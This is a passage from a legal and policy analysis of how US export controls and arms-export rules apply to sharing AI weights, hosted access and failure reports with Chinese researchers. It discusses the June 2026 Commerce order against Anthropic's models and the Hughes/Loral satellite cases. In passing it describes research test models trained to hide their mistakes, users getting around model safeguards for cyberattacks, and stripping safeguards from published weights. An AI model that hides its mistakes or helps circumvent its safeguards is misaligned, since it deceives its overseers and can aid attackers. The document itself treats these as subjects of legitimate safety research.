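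From January 2000, the changed rules let anyone post encryption source code online without a license as long as they notified the government. In 2021 the government dropped the notification requirement for code that uses standard methods, so an American can now post such code on a public website, where anyone in China can download it, without telling the government. It is hard to know how much the free-speech argument contributed to these changes. The government was losing in some courts, but software companies were also complaining that the controls sent their customers to foreign competitors.

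### Whether weights are speech

Mark and Scher think these cases help people who share training algorithms but probably not people who share weights. Engineers write, read and discuss algorithms, much as cryptographers did with Snuffle, but they don't discuss trillions of weights individually. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code because weights are instructions to a machine.

Karn's book and disk contained the same text, so a reader could learn the same things from either. By contrast, printing a model's 70 billion weights would take about 14 million pages at 5,000 numbers to a page, and a person who read them all would learn almost nothing.

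Mark and Scher compare a language model to a skyscraper, whose plans combine structural details that the government may regulate with expressive design choices. They acknowledge that critics could find this separation untenable for a language model because the model produces expression. That objection is reasonable, but a printing press also produces expression, and that does not make its gears speech. The objection seems stronger as a defense of what people write with a model than as a defense of the weights.

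The test model has a better claim to free-speech protection than a commercial model. On Mark and Scher's reading, Snuffle was protected because Bernstein used it to communicate with other academics. Researchers release a test model for a similar purpose, so that colleagues can examine the evidence for a claim. A court could answer that the claim is in the paper and the weights are only a specimen. A biologist who mails a bacterial culture to a colleague is also sharing evidence, but few people would call the culture speech. This answer would probably prevail, because even interpretability researchers have to run experiments on the weights to find out what they mean.

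Even if courts accept that weights are speech, the government might still be able to restrict their export. Mark and Scher describe a 2008 case in which prosecutors had charged an engineer with unlawfully exporting software that simulated nuclear reactions. The engineer argued that code is speech, but the court let the charges stand. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop an American group from teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist organizations. If national security can justify that ban, it can very likely justify requiring a license to privately send a powerful model to a foreign army.

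Publication is harder for the government to restrict, and research papers are the hardest of all. In 1971 the government tried and failed to block the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under the standard from that case, it would have to show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher know of only one case in which a court blocked publication of information that the law treats as secret from the moment someone creates it. In 1979 a judge ordered the magazine *The Progressive* not to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Mark and Scher doubt that speculative risks from AI would meet the standard, although they support secrecy for dangerous AI research and would presumably have preferred the opposite conclusion. The published method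 is therefore much safer from government restriction than the test model.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections regardless. Mark and Scher give similar advice, telling lawmakers to assume a high level of protection, though they are more willing to predict what a court would say. The protections they list for a licensing system are clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

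The 2018 statute behind the dual-use rules exempts BIS from most of the ordinary court review that other agencies face. The lack of court review was one of the defects the Ninth Circuit found in Bernstein's case, and a license requirement for publishing weights would be open to the same objection. The AI Diffusion Rule mostly avoided this problem by not controlling published weights. Congress or BIS would have to address it if either decided that some models are too dangerous for anyone to publish.

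### What controls can do after publication

Even if a government wins this argument in court, it may be too late to stop the weights from spreading. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Khawam thinks export controls can still work, but only if the government applies them at the right chokepoints.

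Advanced chips are an obvious candidate, because a company that downloads a model still needs computers to run it. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 limits on data centers that serve Chinese companies apply above a threshold of 12 million on the government's scale of chip performance. An Nvidia H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 of those chips. The limits could slow a company that wants to train a leading model or serve one to millions of customers. They would do little to stop a few researchers from studying a test model, because that usually takes only a handful of chips.

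This is mostly good news for alignment research, since the chip controls do not prevent small experiments on published weights. They also do not prevent small-scale misuse, because stripping the safeguards from a published model takes about as much computing power as studying them.

### The test model, closed and published

Suppose an American laboratory trains its best closed model to hide its mistakes and wants a Chinese team to study the result. If BIS had enforced the 2025 rule and the original model had been over the threshold, the laboratory would have needed a license to send the weights to China, and BIS would have presumed against granting one. If the laboratory had started from a much smaller model, it would have been free to send the test model to an ordinary Chinese university.

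Since November 19, 2026, the answer has depended mainly on who receives the weights:

| Recipient | Closed test model | Published test model |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen working at the laboratory in California | Probably no license | No license |
| Ordinary Chinese university | Probably no license | No license |
| Zhipu | License | No license |
| Chinese military intelligence | License | No license for the weights, but a US person needs one to help use them |

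The word "probably" is needed for two reasons. One is that researchers sometimes make a test model by removing its safeguards, and such a model might explain how to make ricin to anyone who asks. It is unclear whether sending its weights to China would count as sending those instructions. A careful laboratory would therefore test what a model can explain about weapons before sharing it, even one meant only to hide its mistakes.

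The other difficulty is that the fundamental research exclusion covers only what comes out of the research. A test model made with a little extra training is still mostly the closed model that the laboratory started with. A laboratory that intends to publish the test model therefore has only a weak argument that the exclusion covers the weights before publication and lets it send an early copy even to Zhipu. The argument is stronger if the test model began as a published one.

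Weights count as published, and so fall outside the rules, if anyone can get them and pass them on. Some laboratories may prefer to approve each person who downloads a dangerous model and forbid them to share it. This is sensible for safety, but the weights might not count as published, which would put the laboratory back in the middle column of the table.

Publishing weights also gives away much more than publishing a failure report. The report explains how a model went wrong, but anyone who downloads a test model made from a leading closed model also gets most of the leading model, and could probably train out the bad behavior and keep the rest. Few companies would accept that to let a Chinese team check one finding.

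The practical solution is to build test models from weights that are already public, as Betley and colleagues did with Qwen. An American team can then publish the result without giving away anything valuable, and a Chinese team can rebuild it from the same starting point. However, a finding about a published model may not hold for the strongest closed models, which worry both governments most. If a laboratory wants to share one of these closed models privately, BIS can require a license by letter at any time, without putting weights back on the control list.

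## The June 2026 order restricting Anthropic's models

The Commerce Department used this power on June 12, 2026, when it told Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreigner use its two newest models. The requirement lasted 18 days and applied to some of the people whose job was to make those models safe. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model (one of the most capable available).

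### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies and agencies that use Anthropic's models to find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

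Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter that required a license to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The government was concerned that users could get around the models' safeguards and use the models for cyberattacks.

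Anthropic received the order by letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

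On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which removed the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The partners were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The letter made no exception for Fable 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). For four days, therefore, Anthropic's foreign researchers could work on Mythos 5 without a license but still needed one for Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

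Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. The withdrawal letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter set no criteria for reimposing it and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

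### Whether the order was justified

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, explained the government's side more fully than the letter did. According to his account, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarizes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, officials learned of the weakness from a company that both they and Anthropic trusted, reportedly Amazon. They asked Anthropic to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused. On this account the order was a last resort, and if the government believed that, it had good reason not to spend months writing a rule.

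Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence, that the weakness was narrow, and that other public models could do the same things. It also argued that no company can make safeguards perfect, so applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. It did not object to the government having the power to block a dangerous model, but wanted Congress to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders also asked the government to lift the order, according to AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026). They said the order could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them.

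Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July, testifying that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked who had made that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That would weaken the government's case, although the account comes from Anthropic and strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

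The comparison with other models is probably Anthropic's best argument. If weaker models could do the same things, restricting one company's products did little to keep those abilities from foreign intelligence services. But the comparison covers only what the reported technique had produced. Officials may have worried about what else a determined attacker could get out of a much stronger model.

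### What an is-informed letter can do

BIS usually changes its controls by publishing a rule that applies to every company, but an is-informed letter takes effect at once, applies to one company, and stays private unless somebody leaks it. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to require licenses for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Public restrictions often followed these letters. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person in the world.

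Commerce could impose the license requirement on its own. Kessler told the committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. But the State, Defense and Energy Departments do review license applications, so they could have had a say in any license that Anthropic requested.

One of the letter's two legal grounds was section 744.22(b) of the dual-use rules (EAR). It lets BIS tell a company it needs a license for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, will get the item. Lutnick warned of that risk in the letter, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report carried by iTnews.

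Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern about Chinese spies some factual basis. But the firm calls it unprecedented to use that concern to justify a license requirement for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. An accountant in Toronto, for example, needed a license because of what Chinese spies might do. The government could answer that online accounts are easy to share, so a user anywhere might be acting for Beijing. That argument would also apply to American users, whom the letter did not restrict.

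The other ground was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the dual-use rules. It allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The same section, titled *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* in the U.S. Code, calls for an interagency process, led by the president, to identify those technologies. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice steps in section 4817 and, if not, what allowed it to skip them. Kessler's later answer, about how BIS handles is-informed letters, supports the military-intelligence ground better than this one.

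Lawyers also had trouble identifying what Commerce was controlling. The 2025 rule had covered model weights, but the letter covered the models themselves. Information counts as technology only in relation to some other item, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not name one. The regulatory definition of technology includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and presumably did not refer to AI models.

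### Whether hosted access is an export

Ordinary users never receive the models' weights, so the order can cover them only if exchanging text with a model on a server counts as an export or, for foreigners inside the United States, as a release of technology.

BIS had given companies reason to think that it does not. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes three advisory opinions:

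- In 2009 BIS said that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter when a customer uses that power to produce controlled data and then exports the data.
- In 2011 it concluded that such a company does not need deemed export licenses for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data.
- In 2014 it said that letting customers use software in the cloud, without downloading it, is not an export of the software.

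The 2014 opinion is closest to Anthropic's case, and software companies relied on it to build large international businesses. Latham & Watkins cautions that all three opinions depend on their facts and that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules. The opinions also predate software that can write a cyberattack on request, so Commerce could plausibly argue that a frontier model is different.

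Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds two points against the government. BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone to technology is not a release. The deemed export rule also covers source code but not object code, even though engineers can sometimes derive source code from object code.

Commerce will probably reply that access allows distillation, in which someone sends a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If a Chinese company can copy much of a model's ability this way, access begins to look like a transfer. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to recovering source code from object code, which is possible with a lot of work, but BIS does not treat that possibility as a release. The comparison holds only if distillation is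 also laborious. Even if it isn't, distillation takes a great many questions, so it is a better reason to limit heavy use than to ban a single question.

Another theory is that some answers, like the ricin instructions in the failure report, are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the rules arguably cover such answers. That theory could support an order to block dangerous answers. But to justify banning all foreign use, Rozenshtein argues, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was the point in dispute.

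The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would settle the matter by letting BIS require licenses when foreigners use controlled items over a network. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026. It was in a Senate committee in March, and Mayer Brown described it as still pending on June 30. Critics of the order ask why Congress would need to grant a power that Commerce already has. Senator Dave McCormick, one of the bill's sponsors, said that BIS currently has "no authority to require a license" when foreigners train models on American chips remotely. But McCormick was talking about chips, and legislators sometimes propose a bill to remove doubt about an existing power rather than to create a new one.

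The critics seem to have the better argument about ordinary users, but a weaker one about employees who work directly with the weights. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export controls, and the Harvard Law Review essay accepts that giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology. Interpretability researchers need that access, so the part of the order that was easiest to defend in court could also do the most damage to alignment research inside the company.

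No court has ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and argued that the order went beyond what the law allows. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

### What safety researchers lost

The order's terms are well documented, but its effect on particular research is not. Anthropic did not say in either of its posts how many safety researchers the order affected or which projects stopped.

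Rozenshtein warned on June 15 that a control on the weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. The order did not prevent the fix, since Anthropic trained and tested an improved safeguard before the end of the month. The order may have slowed the work, or Anthropic may have had enough American staff to do it.

Outside evaluators abroad were in a similar position. The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but after June 12 Anthropic would have needed a license to let it use the model again. Chatham House counts foreign safety institutes among those the restrictions shut out, and argues that this weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a crisis. After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos 5 in early June, but the order ended the offer within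 days. The EU's cybersecurity agency did not begin testing the model until September.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first giving it to the British institute, although comparable American organizations did get it, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist to match the administration. That might be a lasting effect of the June order, but Anthropic has not explained its decision, and OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release in September.

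These losses are likely to matter more as models improve. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, argues that evaluators will need more access to sophisticated models to help developers find weaknesses.

### What another letter would do to work with Chinese researchers

The June order treated Chinese and Canadian researchers the same and lasted less than three weeks, so the effect of another such order on joint work with China can only be inferred.

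The June letter covered the models and not descriptions of them, so the published method could still be shared freely and the unpublished failure report would stay under the ordinary rules. A colleague in Shanghai could read the report but could not ask the model the same questions to see whether it still fails. A test model built from a restricted model would probably need a license for every foreign recipient, including the Chinese citizen at the California laboratory, who probably needs none today.

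Hosted access is also the obvious compromise when a company wants a rival to check a closed model. The company keeps its weights, and the rival's researchers run their own tests over the internet. If Commerce can treat each of those sessions as an export, this arrangement needs a license too. A company could apply for one in advance, but a new letter takes effect at once, so a joint study could lose access to the model halfway through.

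The biggest effect might be on hiring. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to identify which foreign nationals, both inside the United States and abroad, could access the restricted models. A laboratory that expects another letter could keep foreign researchers off its newest models from the start. There is no public evidence that any laboratory has done this because of the June order. If one did, Chinese alignment researchers in the United States would lose access without BIS refusing a license.

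The episode could also make companies hesitate to share reports of their models' failures, especially with Chinese laboratories. The order followed a report by Amazon's researchers of a weakness in Fable 5, and the model was off the market within days of its launch. Anthropic responded by committing to share more, at least within the United States. It promised to tell the government quickly about significant weaknesses, and it began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for scoring them. The proposed scale considers how much ability an attacker gains, for how many tasks, how easily they could turn it into an attack, and how easily they could find the technique. If the companies publish the scale, Chinese developers can use it freely, but sharing the scored reports with them may still require a license.

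The government may be able to restrict future models without sending a letter. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate with the voluntary testing process in the June 2 executive order. OpenAI had already limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners in late June, reportedly at the government's request. An informal request can shut out foreign researchers as effectively as an order, but gives them no license to apply for and nothing to challenge in court.

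Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control in 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list, once it has worked out which technical features of a model concern it. A published control would restrict more companies than a letter does, but a laboratory could look up the threshold and choose a model below it for a study with Chinese colleagues. Now, a laboratory may learn that a model is off limits only when the letter arrives.

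## Arms-export rules: the satellite companies that explained Chinese rocket failures

The arms-export rules (ITAR) already restrict what a laboratory that works on weapons may tell foreigners, even if it has received no letter. The closest precedent for sending a failure report to a rival comes from the 1990s, when two American satellite makers, Hughes and Loral, helped Chinese engineers work out why their rockets kept crashing. The companies later agreed to penalties of $52 million, mostly because of that advice.

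### What the engineers told China

Congress responded to the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 by barring federal agencies from spending money to approve launches of American-built satellites on Chinese rockets, according to *China*, a Congressional Research Service report on sanctions. Presidents waived the ban for particular satellites. Chinese launches were cheap, but three of them destroyed American-built satellites within 38 months.

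In 1999, a House select committee chaired by Christopher Cox published the fullest account of what followed. Its chapter *Satellite Launches in the PRC* covers Hughes, and a companion chapter, available on the government archive GovInfo, covers Loral.

Hughes lost satellites on Long March 2E rockets in December 1992 and January 1995. It blamed the fairing, the shell that protects a satellite during launch, and told Chinese engineers enough about the weakness for them to repair it. It also helped them correct their calculations of the stresses on a rocket in flight. The fairing was part of the rocket, so only the State Department could license the disclosure. A Commerce Department official approved it in 1995, believing the fairing was part of the satellite, and later admitted the mistake. According to the committee, the Hughes managers in charge knew when they asked Commerce that only the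 State Department could license it.

On February 15, 1996, a Long March 3B carrying Loral's Intelsat 708 satellite tipped over before it cleared the launch tower, flew for 22 seconds and hit a hillside, destroying a nearby village. Chinese officials reported six deaths, while other estimates run to about 100. China Great Wall Industry Corporation, the state company that sold the launches, traced the crash to a broken wire in the inertial measurement unit, which measures the rocket's orientation.

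Before covering more launches, insurers wanted outsiders to check that finding. Great Wall asked Wah Lim, a senior vice president at Loral, to chair a review. Lim recruited engineers from Loral, Hughes and the German company Daimler-Benz Aerospace, along with several retired experts. The group met Chinese engineers in Palo Alto and Beijing that spring.

The reviewers noticed that a broken wire in that spot did not explain all the data the rocket had sent back. In a report of about 200 pages, they named two other places where the fault might be and recommended tests to tell the three explanations apart. They also advised China to simulate the whole flight, test the rocket's electronics under harsher conditions, tighten quality control and add backups for any part whose failure could destroy the rocket. Nick Yen, a Loral engineer, faxed Great Wall a draft on May 7 and the final version on May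 10. No American official had reviewed either version.

One of the two places was the follow-up frame, another part of the guidance unit. Chinese engineers had ruled it out at the Beijing meetings, but they began testing it about ten days after the final report arrived. By September Great Wall had concluded that the fault was there, in the wiring joints of a small amplifier.

Loral had plenty of warning that it needed a license. State Department licenses for two other satellites barred any discussion of launch failures with China, and one of those licenses arrived a week after the crash. Yen had also raised concerns about Hughes's part in the 1995 investigation. But Loral's president and its export control manager were both in Europe during the first meeting, and its general counsel believed until May 20 that she had stopped the report from going out. By then a Defense Department export analyst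 had read about the fax in *Space News*, a trade paper, and the government had told Loral to halt the review.

### Whether the advice helped Chinese missiles

American agencies disagreed about the damage. The CIA told the State Department in June 1996 that the report revealed no significant missile know-how and posed no proliferation concern. The CIA had reviewed only the preliminary report, and had considered only how it might help China's ballistic missile program. In August the Defense Department saw potential for moderate harm and judged that the reviewers had "very likely led the Chinese to discover the true failure". In 1997 the department's technology security office went further and predicted that Chinese rockets and missiles would become more reliable.

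An interagency team tried to reconcile these views in 1998. It worried most that Chinese engineers had seen "Western diagnostic processes", which they could use after any future rocket or missile failure. The team's conclusions were still in draft when the Cox Committee finished its work.

The committee mostly sided with the Defense Department. It judged that the Long March 3B's guidance system could be adapted for the DF-31, a mobile missile China was planning. But China would have had to toughen the unit for road travel, and the committee conceded that China would more likely choose a better system if it had one. The committee also pointed to Chang Yang, a guidance specialist who attended both sets of meetings and could have told missile designers what he heard.

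The case against Hughes was weaker. Officials agreed that its advice could improve only a missile's reliability, not its range or accuracy, and China's missiles in service at the time did not use fairings. The House Select Committee's technical expert, Alexander Flax, still thought that the lessons could help China build fairings for future missiles, including missiles that carry several warheads.

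China denied having learned anything of the kind. It said in a July 1999 rebuttal, posted online by the American scientists' group FAS (1999), that it had never reinforced the fairing and that later launches had succeeded anyway. Loral likewise told the committee that none of China's improvements to the Long March 3B resulted from the review. The committee answered that China had announced 44 corrective actions in April 1997 that together addressed all of the reviewers' recommendations. Only two of the 44 had clearly appeared in a Chinese briefing a year earlier, before the review began.

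The evidence that the reviewers helped fix the rocket is strong, because China's engineers had dismissed the right answer and then tested it within days of reading the report. They might have come back to it without help, but probably not so soon. The evidence that the review improved a missile is much weaker, because it rests mainly on what Chinese engineers could have passed on and what missile designers could have done with it. By October 2003 China had reported 28 successful launches in a row, which suggests that its rockets had improved but is weak evidence that its missiles had.

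### What the companies paid

The State Department charged the companies with performing a defense service (help with a weapon or other military item, given to a foreign person) without a license. It did not have to show that any missile had improved. In January 2003, a reporter asked what was wrong with Hughes answering its insurers' questions. The State Department (2003) replied that the companies were bound by their licenses and that it had repeatedly warned them against launch failure investigations.

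In 1996 Loral had said that its employees acted in good faith and that the harm "appears to have been minimal". Hughes had denied making any unauthorized export. Neither company took its case to a hearing. According to the Arms Control Association, Lockheed Martin had already settled a similar charge for $13 million in 2000, after giving an assessment of a Chinese rocket motor to a company partly owned by the Chinese government.

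Loral settled in January 2002 for $20 million, without admitting or denying the charges. It paid $14 million to the government over seven years and could spend the rest on better export compliance. USINFO's *Customs Service Probe Hits Loral With $20 Million Fine* (2002) called it the largest fine any American company had paid under the Arms Export Control Act. Loral also had to appoint an outside official to oversee its compliance and give the government remote access to the system that tracked its technical documents. Loral's *Justice Department Declines Further Action* reported that prosecutors had closed their investigation.

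Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business in 2000, settled 123 charges in March 2003 for $32 million. The State Department said $12 million of this was for compliance spending. In a joint statement published by Boeing (2003), the companies expressed regret for not obtaining the licenses, "notwithstanding Hughes' prior public comments to the contrary".

Meanwhile, a 1998 law had moved the licensing of commercial satellites from the Commerce Department back to the State Department from March 1999, so satellites again came under the same rules as weapons. A 2013 law allowed the president to undo this, and in 2014 most commercial satellites returned to the dual-use rules (EAR), although Congress kept its ban on sending them to China. Rockets stayed on the State Department's list throughout. The Cox report also led to restrictions on foreign scientists' visits to American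 weapons laboratories.

### Why public facts did not protect them

Early in the first meeting in Palo Alto, a Loral manager told the reviewers that they could discuss anything in the public domain. The manager would have been right if the rules controlled only technical data. The definition in eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data* excludes public-domain information and the general principles commonly taught in schools and universities.

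But a defense service does not have to include technical data. State Department officials used the example of an encyclopedia article, which an American can give to a foreigner without a license. If an experienced engineer brings out the same article during a technical discussion of the foreigner's rocket, the engineer may be performing a defense service, because knowing which facts matter is itself expertise. In the *Consent Agreement Between U.S. Department of State and Space Systems/Loral, Inc*, Loral accepted that the controls apply even when all the information is public and the weapon is foreign.

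Under eCFR's *§ 120.32 Defense service*, military training and military advice also count as defense services. Brown University's *Defense Services* warns faculty that even fundamental research results can become part of a defense service if used to train a foreign military unit. The State Department (2024) proposed a new definition, partly to cover work not already controlled that gives foreigners a critical military or intelligence advantage, but the old definition was still in force in June 2026.

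The arms-export clause on fundamental research protects only work at accredited American universities, while the dual-use exclusion also covers company laboratories. Under CustomsMobile's *§ 120.34*, a university team loses the protection if it accepts limits on publication, or if the government pays for the work and controls who may see the results. According to guidance from the University of South Florida, unpublished results may not count as public domain unless the responsible agency has approved their release.

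An American who needs an arms-export license for China is unlikely to get one. The rules set a policy of denying licenses to export weapons and defense services to certain countries (FindLaw). The State Department (2024) noted that China is one of them when it announced a $51 million settlement with Boeing over violations that included sending technical data there. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the State Department can issue multiyear approvals much as BIS does, but these are little use to a company that wants to share information with China.

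Most exemptions from the license requirement also exclude the countries on this list. Under eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*, universities may share some unclassified technical data with full-time foreign employees who live in the United States, but not with Chinese nationals. The general exemption that still covers China is for data that a government agency has approved for public release. Some exemptions for transfers by the US government also still apply, so officials may be able to tell China things that a company could not.

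### A professor and two graduate students

The satellite cases ended in settlements, but the government has also used the arms-export rules to send an academic to prison. John Reece Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, was a consultant on an Air Force project to develop plasma actuators for small military drones. These devices use electrically charged gas to help control an aircraft.

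Roth brought two graduate students onto the project, Xin Dai from China and Sirous Nourgostar from Iran. Its managers at first kept Dai away from controlled data, but Dai eventually gained access to weekly progress reports. Both students also had access to a test device built for the project. When Roth asked to give Nourgostar a larger role, the university's export control officer concluded that the data was controlled and warned Roth not to take any of it on an upcoming trip to China. Roth took a printed report anyway, along with electronic files that nobody opened, and had Dai email a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's account.

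A jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, wire fraud and 15 counts of unlicensed exports, and the trial judge sentenced him to four years. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit upheld the convictions. Roth had argued that the data he handled did not yet concern a weapon, because the team planned to test the actuators on a commercially available aircraft before putting them on a military one. Judge Boyce Martin (2011), in *USA v. John Roth, et al*, rejected this argument because the project's final goal was a military drone and the controls cover every stage of work toward it.

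The court also held that prosecutors had to prove only that Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, not that he knew the data was on the US Munitions List, the State Department's list of controlled military items. This leaves some room for honest mistakes. The trial judge had told the jury that someone who believes in good faith that their conduct is lawful does not act willfully, but Roth had trouble claiming good faith after so many people had warned him.

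### When alignment work becomes weapons work

A paper might explain how to make an image-recognition model report when it is unsure of its answer, and test the method on photographs of dogs and road signs. Such a paper is not technical data, because nobody needs it to build or repair any particular weapon. Researchers can therefore post it online without asking the State Department. The arms-export rules require approval for public release only when the information would be technical data without that approval.

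Suppose an American contractor then adapts the method to a drone that searches for missile launchers. It collects pictures of launchers, writes code that connects the method to the drone's camera, and sets how uncertain the model must be before it refers a decision to a human operator. That code is software directly related to a weapon, and the test results are information needed to modify it. Both are technical data, even though the public paper contains most of the underlying idea.

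The method can also come under the rules without any new code. Chinese military engineers may attend an open lecture in Chicago by one of the paper's authors and take notes. But if one of those engineers asks afterward how to fit the method to a missile's target seeker, and the author sketches an answer, the author has probably performed a defense service, even if the whole answer is in the paper.

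Roth's case also creates a problem for laboratories with military contracts. A team hired to make a weapon's AI more dependable will often begin with a civilian model, because it is cheaper and safer to test. Under the court's reasoning, results from those early tests may count as technical data if the project's purpose is to improve the weapon. A team that got the same results in a civilian study could be free to share them. A professor who runs both kinds of project would be wise to use separate students, computers and notes for each.

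An ordinary commercial model probably does not become a military item just because an army buys it, any more than a word processor does. Models that a company trains further for military customers are harder to classify, and much depends on what the extra training was for.

### A failure report about a targeting system

The unpublished failure report is a very different case if it concerns a weapon. Suppose an American company supplies the US Army with a model that labels vehicles in drone video. In trials at dusk, the model mistakes ambulances for missile launchers. The report describes the error, traces it to too few evening pictures in the training data, and explains how the engineers retrained the model.

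The company might be able to tell a Chinese colleague that image models tend to do badly in conditions missing from their training data, since any university course on the subject teaches this. It would need a license to share the cause of the error or the repair, in speech or in writing, because both are information for testing and modifying a military item. Unlike the civilian report with the ricin transcript, this report can't be made safe to share by removing a single dangerous page, because the explanation of the failure is both the controlled part and the useful part.

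The company could not easily avoid the problem by publishing the report either, because it would need a government agency's approval. The agency would have to weigh the report's value to researchers against its value to an enemy who wants to know when American drones' vision systems perform poorly. An army has good reason to keep that secret, even from people who only want to make such systems safer.

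Suppose the faulty system is Chinese, and its developers ask an American alignment researcher why it keeps choosing ambulances. The researcher could answer entirely from published papers, without revealing any American secret, but the answer would still be a defense service, as in the Loral case.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

American agencies do not seem to have published any assessment of an AI failure report like the ones they made of Loral's, so the comparison has to be drawn from the rocket case. The reviewers in 1996 read a Chinese explanation of a Chinese failure, noticed what it left out and suggested what to test next, all without giving China any American designs. An alignment researcher who reads a Chinese laboratory's account of a misbehaving model could help in the same way, and one good suggestion might save the laboratory months.

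The fear of revealing diagnostic methods seems less justified for AI. Researchers in both countries publish many of their techniques for diagnosing why a model misbehaves, and anyone can practice them on models whose weights are public. Chinese weapons engineers would therefore learn less about diagnosis in general from American alignment researchers than rocket engineers supposedly learned in Palo Alto. The weapons engineers could still learn a lot about their own system.

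It is harder to say whether advice about a civilian system would carry over to a weapon. The Cox Committee had to argue that China could toughen a rocket's guidance unit for use in a missile. A military contractor can start from the same model that runs a chatbot, so there is less to adapt. But three versions of the Long March rocket shared one guidance system, so a repair to one applied to all three, whereas a model can behave quite differently after further training, and an explanation of the chatbot's failures may no longer fit.

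Reliability is also harder to separate from accuracy in a targeting system. Officials could say that Hughes's advice might make a missile more reliable without making it more accurate. But a model that stops mistaking ambulances for launchers is more accurate by definition, and it will probably waste fewer missiles. In this respect the government has more reason to worry about AI than it had about rockets. The main exception is a fix that makes the system more cautious, for instance by passing doubtful cases to a human, which could spare the ambulances but make the weapon slower.

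The United States may also have more to gain from helping, most obviously if the advice stopped a Chinese early-warning system from raising false alarms. The State Department could consider that benefit when reviewing a license application, but it would start from a policy of denial. The definition of a defense service also has no exception for advice that prevents accidents.

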